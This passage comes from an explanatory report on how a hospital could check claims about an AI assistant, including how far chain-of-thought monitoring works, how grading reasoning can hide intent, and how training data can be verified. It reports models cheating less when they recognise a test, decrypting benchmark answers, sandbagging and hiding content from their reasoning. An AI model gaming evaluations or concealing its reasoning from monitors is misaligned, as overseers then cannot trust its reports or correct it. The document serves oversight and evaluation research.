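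*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes 13 such evaluations, covering 24 test environments. In almost all of them, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and answers. This held even when the monitor saw only the reasoning, although monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning also tended to make a model easier to monitor. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have inflated the scores of the OpenAI models they monitored.

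The advantage varied between tests. In one environment, every tool the model needed was broken or missing, and the monitor missed some cases in which the model falsely reported success. Guan and colleagues suggest that the model probably didn't need to write out any reasoning to tell such a simple lie. Monitors also scored very low on a test of sycophancy that asked models to judge who was in the wrong in real-life anecdotes. This matters for claim C, that training did not reward agreement with users, because even with the chain of thought in its record, the hospital might not be able to tell when the assistant agreed with a nurse to please the nurse.

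One remedy is to ask the model afterwards whether, for example, a hint affected its answer. OpenAI found that this improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor was given only the model's reply to the follow-up question and not the new chain of thought.

### How grading the reasoning can remove information

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its reasoning, or chain of thought, and then an answer, and a grader, often another language model, scores the attempt. If the grader receives only the answer, two attempts with the same answer get the same score, whatever their reasoning contains. Training then favours reasoning that leads to good answers but does not directly discourage candid remarks. OpenAI gives this as a reason to expect the chain of thought to be informative.

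If the grader also sees the reasoning, however, training can remove the evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. Suppose the grader gives a low score whenever the reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut. The model can then get a higher score by no longer taking the shortcut, or by taking it without mentioning it, and the grader may reward both equally.

In one training run, Guan and colleagues rewarded a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The reasoning became much shorter and the monitorability score dropped sharply. The score kept falling after the length had stabilised, and some of the reasoning came to consist of single filler words such as "Weasel". Anyone who read a sample of those conversations would have noticed the change.

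In another run, Guan and colleagues penalised the model only for mentioning three topics, one of which was reward hacking, meaning getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The score fell on just one of the 13 evaluations, and only slightly. They suspect the effect was small because these topics rarely came up in training. The result suggests that damage from a narrow penalty does not spread far, but it also means that a narrow loss of information could go unnoticed if none of the tests covers it.

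*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several companies and institutions, warned about this weakness before the disclosures of 2026. It calls the monitoring of written reasoning promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought.

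### The accidental grading incidents

Anthropic reported in a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to the reward function in about 8 per cent of training episodes (attempts at a task). The AI safety research organisation Redwood Research wrote in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

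Anthropic had already found a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, which showed graders the model's reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly late in training. Graders could also see the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because the company had not decided whether to prevent this. Redwood Research thinks the 8 per cent error significantly reduces confidence that the written reasoning would reveal an intent to misbehave. It adds that the error weakens Anthropic's overall safety argument less, because the company's risk report does not rely much on such reasoning.

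Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the training of several recent models. OpenAI found the error after it built a system to detect this kind of grading automatically and ran it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of trajectories (records of complete attempts). OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability.

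A simple audit might have caught the larger errors. Redwood Research suggests that someone who inspected 100 random examples of exactly what the grader received would probably have noticed the 8 per cent error, if they knew to look for chains of thought. If a fraction f of examples is affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one affected example is 1 − (1 − f)^100.

| Training | Share of attempts affected | Chance that 100 random examples include one |
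|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | about 8% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | under 1% |

To catch rarer errors, a developer could automatically alter the chain of thought in many stored attempts, leave everything else the same, and check whether the scores change.

### What OpenAI's evidence rules out

OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research before publication, and Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The company's two main pieces of evidence were that giving the grader access to the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected, but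 it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that did not about as often as two graders without access agreed when their instructions differed slightly. This is good evidence against a large effect from seeing the reasoning, but small effects are harder to exclude because graders are noisy. If slightly different instructions alone produce disagreement 3 per cent of the time, as the reviewer thinks plausible, the comparison could miss an extra 1 per cent caused by seeing the reasoning.

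The reviewer gives a hypothetical example. Suppose the model's reasoning mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1 per cent of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal but otherwise reason as before. The monitorability score could then stay constant, because the rest of the reasoning would be just as informative.

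The share of all trajectories involved would be 1.5 per cent times 0.1 per cent, or 1.5 in 100,000. The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high for this scenario. Even the correct share could mean a lot of training. If the run contained ten trillion tokens (fragments of text), the reviewer's rough guess, about 150 million of them would be in those trajectories. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that is enough to change what the model writes, partly because the company keeps the scale of its training confidential.

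OpenAI ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, and they did not substantially change the properties the researchers measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties but pointed out that others, such as rare mentions of a bad goal, might change at a different speed.

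The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The reviewer saw perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the grading had taught the models to leave misaligned goals or other worrying things out of their chain of thought. Even then, the chain of thought would probably show when a model was attempting something damaging. The greater loss would be of early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals.

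The reviewer also thought that other causes might matter more than the accidental grading. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on uninformative reasoning. Training on final answers can also affect the reasoning, even if the grader has no access to it.

Accepting these conclusions requires some trust in OpenAI. The first draft left out information that the reviewer needed. OpenAI added the most important answers on request, but some statements still rest on evidence it did not share. The reviewer writes that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people. External reviews like this one, or the one the evaluator METR did for an Anthropic risk report, can reduce the need for trust only as far as the company lets the reviewer see the evidence.

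### A defeater that the record does not contain

Suppose the hospital planted errors in test conversations, along with reasoning that mentioned the problem, and its monitor caught 90 per cent of them. With 3 million clean conversations, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous advice is then 1.1 in a million. The developer later discloses that a grader had penalised reasoning that expressed doubt about a dose. If the monitor catches only half of such errors when the reasoning doesn't mention the doubt, the limit rises to 2.0 in a million, even though the 3 million conversations are the same.

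The disclosure undercuts the evidence. It removes the hospital's reason for believing that the monitor would have caught dangerous advice, though it does not show that the assistant gave any.

The effect on claim D can be greater. Suppose the assistant might secretly favour one drug supplier under a certain condition, which has occurred once. If a biased assistant had a 0.8 probability of mentioning the supplier's interests in its reasoning, it had a 0.2 probability of leaving clean reasoning. An impartial assistant would certainly have left clean reasoning, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.2, or 5, in favour of the claim. If training had taught the assistant never to mention such interests, the ratio would be 1, and the clean reasoning would not be evidence either way.

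The hospital may not be able to rely on experienced readers to notice from the text that someone had graded it. In its article on Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping training pressure off the chain of thought, and noted that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe an intent to misbehave. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought. Redwood Research's example was an older model, o3, and the accidental grading may have had no effect on what later models write, so the observation about the text could still be correct. Still, the grading came to light only when OpenAI searched its training runs.

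A hospital that relies on the chain of thought should therefore ask the developer whether any grader saw it and, if so, in what share of training and on which tasks. The hospital should also allow for missed cases when it reports its results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did this when it counted how often models cheated in its evaluations. It checked its monitor against examples people had found by hand, but still presented the counts as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some instances.

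### Reasoning that a model does not write down

A chain of thought can also be uninformative even if it was never graded, because a model may not need to write its reasoning down. A model runs a computation through all its layers for every word it produces. A larger model does more computation per word, so it can do more of its reasoning internally.

In May 2026, AISI researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published *Loss of Oversight*, which assesses how long current oversight methods are likely to work, based on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. They call the chain of thought the most informative signal now available. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, for tasks where harmful actions are obviously harmful. They identify more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, for instance if developers adopt designs in which models reason entirely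 in internal numbers.

The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant, and whether monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, says existing methods largely work well on today's systems. It also warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on.

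By December, AISI had measurements from its pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The models tested before it could do this only for problems estimated to take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

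Most dosing questions probably take a pharmacist less than 40 minutes. The comparison between mathematics and pharmacology is loose, but a hospital whose assistant uses such a model should not assume that the assistant had to write down the considerations that determined its answer.

When Astra came out, safety researchers said they thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The 2025 position paper, which OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote, had asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results for its leading reasoning models, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability that includes an evaluation by AISI.

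Another measurable property is controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning may contain. For example, a tester might ask a model to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent for instructions about its final output. OpenAI concluded at the time that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring.

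AISI found that when testers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, more recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, although they still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, so the hospital can't use this result to estimate its monitor's sensitivity.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines where the two abilities come from. Models get better at reasoning without writing when pretraining improves their text prediction, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. The earlier study found that controllability fell with more reinforcement learning, so its reassuring result may not apply to current training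 methods. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Developers can also train in the opposite direction, to make a model's reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages the chain of thought to retain as much information as possible about the model's output. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one. It substantially restored monitorability in test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it made the behaviour of unaltered models easier to predict on three safety benchmarks. A hospital could reasonably give a record more weight if the developer had used such a method and measured the result on the model it released. However,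 the experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the effects of such training carry over from the training environment to real use.

### When models recognise a test

The hospital's case also relies on tests. They support what the hospital believed about the assistant before it went into use, and they cover situations that do not occur in ordinary traffic. Test results apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Many models now recognise when they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result.

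peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's models a task that they could cheat on, with and without an opening line announcing that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could underestimate its cheating by a factor of about five.

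Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how models behaved in safety tests with how OpenAI's agents handled similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. An assessor therefore can't correct a test result by a standard amount, or even assume that the model behaves worse in real use than in the test.

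AI models commonly recognise when they are being tested, but how this affects their behaviour is often unclear. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that test recognition in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months.

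Measures of ability can also be unreliable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. In those cases, a correct answer was not evidence that the model could find the information by searching.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, comes from reading models' chains of thought. If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers will find it harder to tell which test results to distrust.

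A record of real conversations largely avoids this problem because it contains the behaviour the hospital wants to know about. The hospital should therefore keep staged conversations out of its count of 3 million. It also needs to be careful when it checks for favouritism by swapping the suppliers' names in stored questions and resubmitting them. If the altered questions look artificial, the assistant may treat them as a test, and an impartial answer would then be weaker evidence of how it answers nurses.

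## Finding out what data a model was trained on

The hospital's monitoring record provides almost no evidence for or against claim B, that the model's training data contained no patient records. Suppose a model trained on patient records had a 5 per cent chance of recognisably reproducing one somewhere in 3 million ordinary conversations. Finding none in those conversations would then favour the claim by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. To learn more, the hospital has to question the model deliberately or examine how the developer trained it.

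The hospital can sometimes prove from a model's outputs that a particular item, such as a certain patient's discharge letter, was in the training data. But to confirm Claim B, the hospital would need to show that the developer kept out a whole kind of data, and outputs cannot prove that. The hospital might also ask whether the developer built the model from another company's model, for example by training on that model's outputs, because the other model may have learned from patient records too.

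### How membership inference works

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model whether a given item was in its training data. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes it as computing a score for the item and predicting that the item was in the data if the score reaches a threshold.

To test whether a model was trained on a particular discharge letter, the tester obtains the probability that the model gives to each word, based on the words before it, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities. Training raises the probabilities that a model gives to its training text, so a high average is some evidence that the letter was in the training data.

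However, a routine letter full of stock phrases is predictable to any model. The tester can correct for this by running the letter through a reference model, a similar model trained without the letter, and subtracting the reference model's average from the hospital model's. If the hospital's model averages −2.0 and the reference model averages −2.3, the score is 0.3.

A more elaborate method, the likelihood-ratio attack, compares the model with many models that the tester trains for the purpose. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) calls it the gold standard for high-precision inference, but notes that it needs hundreds of these models, which limits its use. It also stresses that testers should judge a method by how many training items it finds at a very low false positive rate (the share of items outside the training data that are wrongly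 flagged).

### The missing comparison

The false positive rate is also the main difficulty. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody outside the developer can establish this rate for a large commercial model. A tester who accuses a developer of training on a letter needs to know how often the test would give the same result if the developer had left the letter out. Finding out requires training models on all the same data except the letter. Outsiders don't know what the rest of the data was, and retraining a large model would be too expensive even if they did.

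The most common substitute is to score letters written after the model's training ended, which cannot have been in its training data. But newer letters mention newer drugs and may differ in style, so they may score lower than the old letters even if the model was trained on neither.

Another substitute is to compare a published text with drafts that the author never published. This comparison is flawed because publishing a text changes what other people write, and the developer may have trained on their writing. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have been trained on reviews, news and encyclopaedia articles about the character.

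*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how an accused developer could exploit such weaknesses in court. An auditor shows the judge a list of private items the test has flagged and the test's low false positive rate. The developer responds with new items that closely resemble the flagged ones but were certainly not in the training data. In the experiments, the false positive rate on such lookalikes was up to several thousand times higher than the overall rate. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar items that a model has memorised, but not which item in the group was in the training data.

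For claim B, it may not matter which item the developer used. If the test flags a patient's letter only because the developer used a similar letter about another patient, the claim is still false. But the claim could be true if the similar letter was an invented example from a medical textbook.

### Three methods that can prove inclusion

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence because each has a false positive rate that someone can calculate or safely treat as tiny.

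A canary is a random string that the owner of a text plants in it before anyone collects the text for training. Suppose the hospital had given each discharge letter a random nine-digit reference number. There are a billion possible numbers. To test a letter, the hospital scores the model on every possible number in that position and ranks the results. If the model learned nothing from the letter, the real number is equally likely to have any rank, so

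false positive rate ≤ k / 1,000,000,000

where k is the lowest rank that the hospital would accept as proof. If it accepts any rank in the top 10 million, the false positive rate is at most 1 per cent. If it accepts only first place, the rate is one in a billion. It can also save work by comparing the real number with 999 random alternatives, in which case first place has a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

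Several weak results can combine into stronger evidence. If the hospital tests 20 letters and every real number ranks in the top half, the probability of this by chance is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. This calculation holds only if the hospital chose each number at random and the number did not influence other texts. An invisible string in a web page meets the second condition better than a reference number that also appears on invoices. The hospital also has to plant its canaries before the developer collects the data, so they can help it test future models but not the assistant it already has.

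A watermark spreads the random signal through the whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and a language model writes or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green words. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference. Zhang and colleagues cite a passage with 28 green words, where about 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of getting 28 by chance is 7 in 100 trillion. Testers have detected the preference in trained models with high confidence when as little as 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. Hospitals would probably hesitate to use this method on patient records because a program would have to reword them.

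Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a long passage of the text. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts the tester tried, divided by the number of plausible continuations. If the passage is 50 words long and each word has only two plausible options, there are 2^50, or about a million billion, possible passages. A tester who tries 1,000 prompts then has roughly a one in a trillion chance of getting the right passage from a model that has never seen it. The estimate assumes that all the continuations are about equally likely, so it does not work for predictable text, such as "5 6 7 8" after "1 2 3 4".

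### What experiments in 2026 added

Extraction can also work on commercial models, despite their safeguards against it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3, nearly word for word, without bypassing any safeguards. They obtained 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. Their experiments covered eleven books still in copyright, and most of the experiments yielded 10 per cent or less. A famous book probably appears in training data many times, at least in part, while a discharge letter may appear once.

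Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of membership inference so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its data and training procedure. They repeated a whole stage of its training, on 50 billion tokens, and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs. They then had a reference that such tests normally lack, because the institute's original model had seen the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents.

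When documents were inserted once, training raised the inserted document's predictability more than its partner's in 85 per cent of pairs. But the gain varied so much between documents that, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the test found only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. At those rates, if one in 500 tested documents is in the data, more than 99 per cent of flagged documents will be false alarms. Methods without a reference model did little better than chance. No outsider would have such a perfect reference model for a commercial model, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to what the hospital could expect.

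Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers were much easier to detect when the training data contained more copies of them. The last two columns below show the results of applying Bayes' rule to their figures, for someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that the paper was in the data.

| Copies in the training data | Share of papers the test finds | Confidence after a positive result | Confidence after a negative result |
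|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 14% | 93% | 46% |
| 4 | 41% | 98% | 37% |
| 8 | 79% | 99% | 18% |

The detection rates are rough, because they come from only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. Short, formulaic documents were easier to find. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test found 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. Discharge letters may resemble the posts more than the papers.

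Collections are also easier to detect than single documents. A tester needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The tester needed 87 pairs when the reference was weaker, in this case the model as it was before this stage of training. The hospital could use this approach if it had a good reference model and had kept back some letters that no developer could have obtained.

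The hospital would need to choose its comparison letters carefully. Scientific papers that nobody had inserted also became more predictable, by 0.042 units per token on average, probably because the model had trained on so many other papers. Inserting a paper added only 0.023. Without closely matched comparison letters, a hospital could therefore mistake training on other hospitals' letters for training on its own. Training on other hospitals' letters would still refute claim B, but training on published case reports could produce the same effect without refuting it.

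### Why outputs cannot prove exclusion

A positive result can be strong evidence that an item was in the training data, but the table shows that a negative result is weak evidence that an item was absent if it would have appeared only once. A document's effect on the model also fades as training continues. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end of the stage. A commercial model may also refuse to recite a text that its weights contain.

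Even a perfect test for individual records would not establish claim B, because the claim covers every patient record in the world and the hospital can test only the ones it holds. Finding one record that was used in training would refute the claim, but negative results cannot rule out that the model was trained on untested records. A record can also be used in training without leaving any trace, as the earlier example of two identical models showed.

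To check that documents were excluded from training, someone has to search the training data. Banaei and colleagues did this before their experiment to make sure that OLMo had not already been trained on the documents they wanted to insert. They searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for any overlap of at least 40 words, and removed 156 documents that turned up. They note that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. A search for patient records in general would be harder, because the searcher wouldn't have their exact words. Any such search also requires access to the data, which laws on disclosing training data may not provide, and confidence that these are the data the developer used.

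### One model, several possible training logs

A developer might try to show what data a model was trained on by providing a training log. In each update, the training algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes how each example would change the weights, and applies the average change. The log stores each batch and the weights before and after the update. A checker can repeat an update and see whether it produces the recorded weights. Researchers call such a log a proof of learning.

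Different batches of training examples can produce the same average update. Suppose a batch contains two examples, one of which would raise a certain weight by 3 and the other by 1. The average is 2, the same as for a batch of two examples that would each raise it by 2. A real model has far more weights, so an exact match is hard to find, but a close one may be enough. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi and colleagues called this substitution forging and used it to argue that weights do not always identify a unique set of training data.

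*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed how a developer could use forging to deny a correct accusation that it trained on a particular item. For each update that used the item, the method tries many batches without it and picks the one with the closest effect. The resulting logs omitted the item but led to nearly the same weights for at least 98.8 per cent of the images in a set of handwritten digits, and for 87.8 per cent in a set of small photographs. The method does not work for unusual items, because nothing else in the data has a similar effect. A developer could therefore probably forge a log that omits a routine discharge letter more easily than one that omits a report on a very rare disease.

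Forged logs are not perfect, however. Even an honest log does not reproduce exactly, because computers round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time. But *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that when a forger replaced a whole batch, the mismatch was usually at least 10,000 times larger than this normal variation. A checker who knows the normal variation would notice a mismatch that large.

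The exception is a single item in a large batch when the model is trained with low-precision arithmetic. One example hardly affects the batch average, and coarser rounding hides more of its effect. In this case the mismatch was sometimes less than ten times normal variation, or fell within it. The largest model in these tests had only 5.7 million weights. In the stage of OLMo 2 1B's training that Banaei and colleagues repeated, each update averaged over about 2 million tokens, so one letter of a few hundred tokens would have had very little influence on it.

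A checker also has to decide how far the results of repeated training may differ from the original. In one test with a small model, repeating the training on a different type of chip produced differences of one in a million, while repeating it on the same chip reproduced the results to within one in a hundred million. A checker who allowed only the smaller difference would reject an honest developer whose chips were of a different type from the checker's.

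For claim B, a log without patient records is therefore better evidence that the model wasn't trained on a whole archive than that it wasn't trained on a single letter. To hide an archive, the developer would have to replace many examples in many batches, and each replacement adds to the mismatch.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a complete and accurate list of the training data may not reveal what a model learned from it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything but the numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the resulting lists. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it often named the teacher's, although the animal never appeared in those lists.

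If this happened generally, nobody could rely on reading synthetic training data to rule out hidden preferences, including a preference for a drug supplier. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends heavily on how the student model is trained. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights.

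The effect also depended on context. Before fine-tuning, the open model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when given none. At rank 2, the figure was 1 per cent even with matching instructions. Preferences for some animals, such as the dolphin, did not transfer at any rank, and the effect did not appear in Llama 3.1, another open model.

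These results make it less likely that traits routinely spread through ordinary training, but some concern remains. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Nief and colleagues could not investigate why, because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method. The effect can also be very large in favourable conditions. The share of wolf answers reached 97.9 per cent when the researchers used a different standing instruction in both training and testing.

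If a student model shows a trait only under the instructions it had in training, those instructions act as a trigger, and the model will look normal when tested under different ones. The hospital should ask which standing instructions the developer used in fine-tuning and test the assistant with those as well as the hospital's own. It should also ask which model produced any synthetic data, because screening the data for suspicious examples would not find a preference hidden in ordinary-looking numbers.

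### Testing whether one model derives from another

A developer may not say which model it started from, and comparing its model's outputs with those of a suspected source model can mislead. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that two models trained independently on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles one derived from it.

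Their alternative uses the fact that a model retains recent training data better than older data. Suppose Alice trained a model on examples in a random order and suspects that Bob's model derives from it. She measures how well Bob's model predicts each of her examples, and checks whether it predicts the later ones better. If Bob's model is independent of hers, any correlation with her random order is due to chance, so she can calculate exactly how likely a correlation as strong as the one she found would be, whatever data Bob used.

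This avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues identified, because the random order takes the place of the missing comparison. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried it on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a result by chance was about one in 100 million or less. They also developed two versions for when Alice has only text that Bob's model produced. One needs a few hundred tokens, but Alice has to repeat the last part of her training several times. The other needs several hundred thousand tokens but no retraining. Only someone who knows the original training order can run any of these tests, so the hospital would need the cooperation of the developer whose model it suspects.

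These 40 models inherited their weights from the original. A distilled model inherits none of the original's weights and learns only from its outputs, so the trace may be much fainter. The test's success with fine-tuned models does not show that it would detect this fainter trace.

Distillation became a political issue in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), puts the extracted text at billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. It also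 lists the American models each company targeted (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

The advisory's summary mainly describes how the companies got access. It mentions cloud providers, resellers that conceal who is asking, proxies that get around geographic restrictions, and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. A provider's monitoring records could supply evidence of this kind by showing that linked accounts sent millions of systematic requests. Such records can show that someone collected a model's outputs and, if the accounts are reliably linked to a company, which company did. Request logs alone cannot show whether the company then trained on the outputs, or on how many of them. The agencies state that DeepSeek used them to train its R1 and V3 models, but establishing that would take evidence from the training itself or a test that can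 detect distillation in the finished model.

### Verifying a training record

A developer that wants others to believe its training record can make the record harder to falsify. The least demanding step is to sign the log during training. For each batch and each saved set of weights, the developer computes a short digital fingerprint and publishes it with a signature and a date. If anyone later changed the log, its fingerprints would no longer match the published ones. Signing takes few resources, even for the largest models, but it only shows that the log has not changed since it was signed. A developer could record forged batches from the start, and Kong and colleagues' method can prepare them during training.

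The developer can close much of this gap by publishing fingerprints of the whole dataset and of the random seed before training begins. The seed determines the order of the examples, as it does for OLMo, so a forger can no longer pick whichever batch fits.

An auditor can then repeat part of the training. Checking every update would take as much computation as the original training, so Kong and colleagues suggest checking a subset, such as the largest updates. Checking 300 updates picked at random from a stage with 23,852 would instead take about 1.3 per cent of that stage's original computation. If the developer had forged 1 per cent of the updates to hide an archive of patient records, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one forgery. If the developer had forged a single update to hide one letter, the chance would be only 1.3 per cent. Even if the sample included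 a forged update, the auditor would still have to tell it from normal variation.

Saving the weights also takes a lot of storage. A model with a billion weights takes up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving it after all 23,852 updates would take about 48 terabytes, and a model a thousand times larger would need a thousand times as much. Developers usually save the weights less often. In the OLMo run, the weights were saved every 1,000 updates, so an auditor has to repeat at least 1,000 updates to check anything. Banaei and colleagues' work shows that outsiders can repeat an entire stage for a model of this size if they have the data, the seed and the saved weights, but commercial developers rarely release any of these.

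A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it trained a model as claimed, without handing over its data. This kind of cryptographic proof convinces a checker that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies it to unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a model, and defends against two known forging methods. Such a proof can be quick to check, but producing one takes far more computation than the training step it covers, which is a serious obstacle for models with billions of weights.

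Even a flawless proof would show only that the model was trained on a particular set of files. If those files included patient records labeled "web text", claim B would be false even though the proof was valid. Somebody the hospital trusts would still have to search the files.

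## Finding out what a model was trained to pursue

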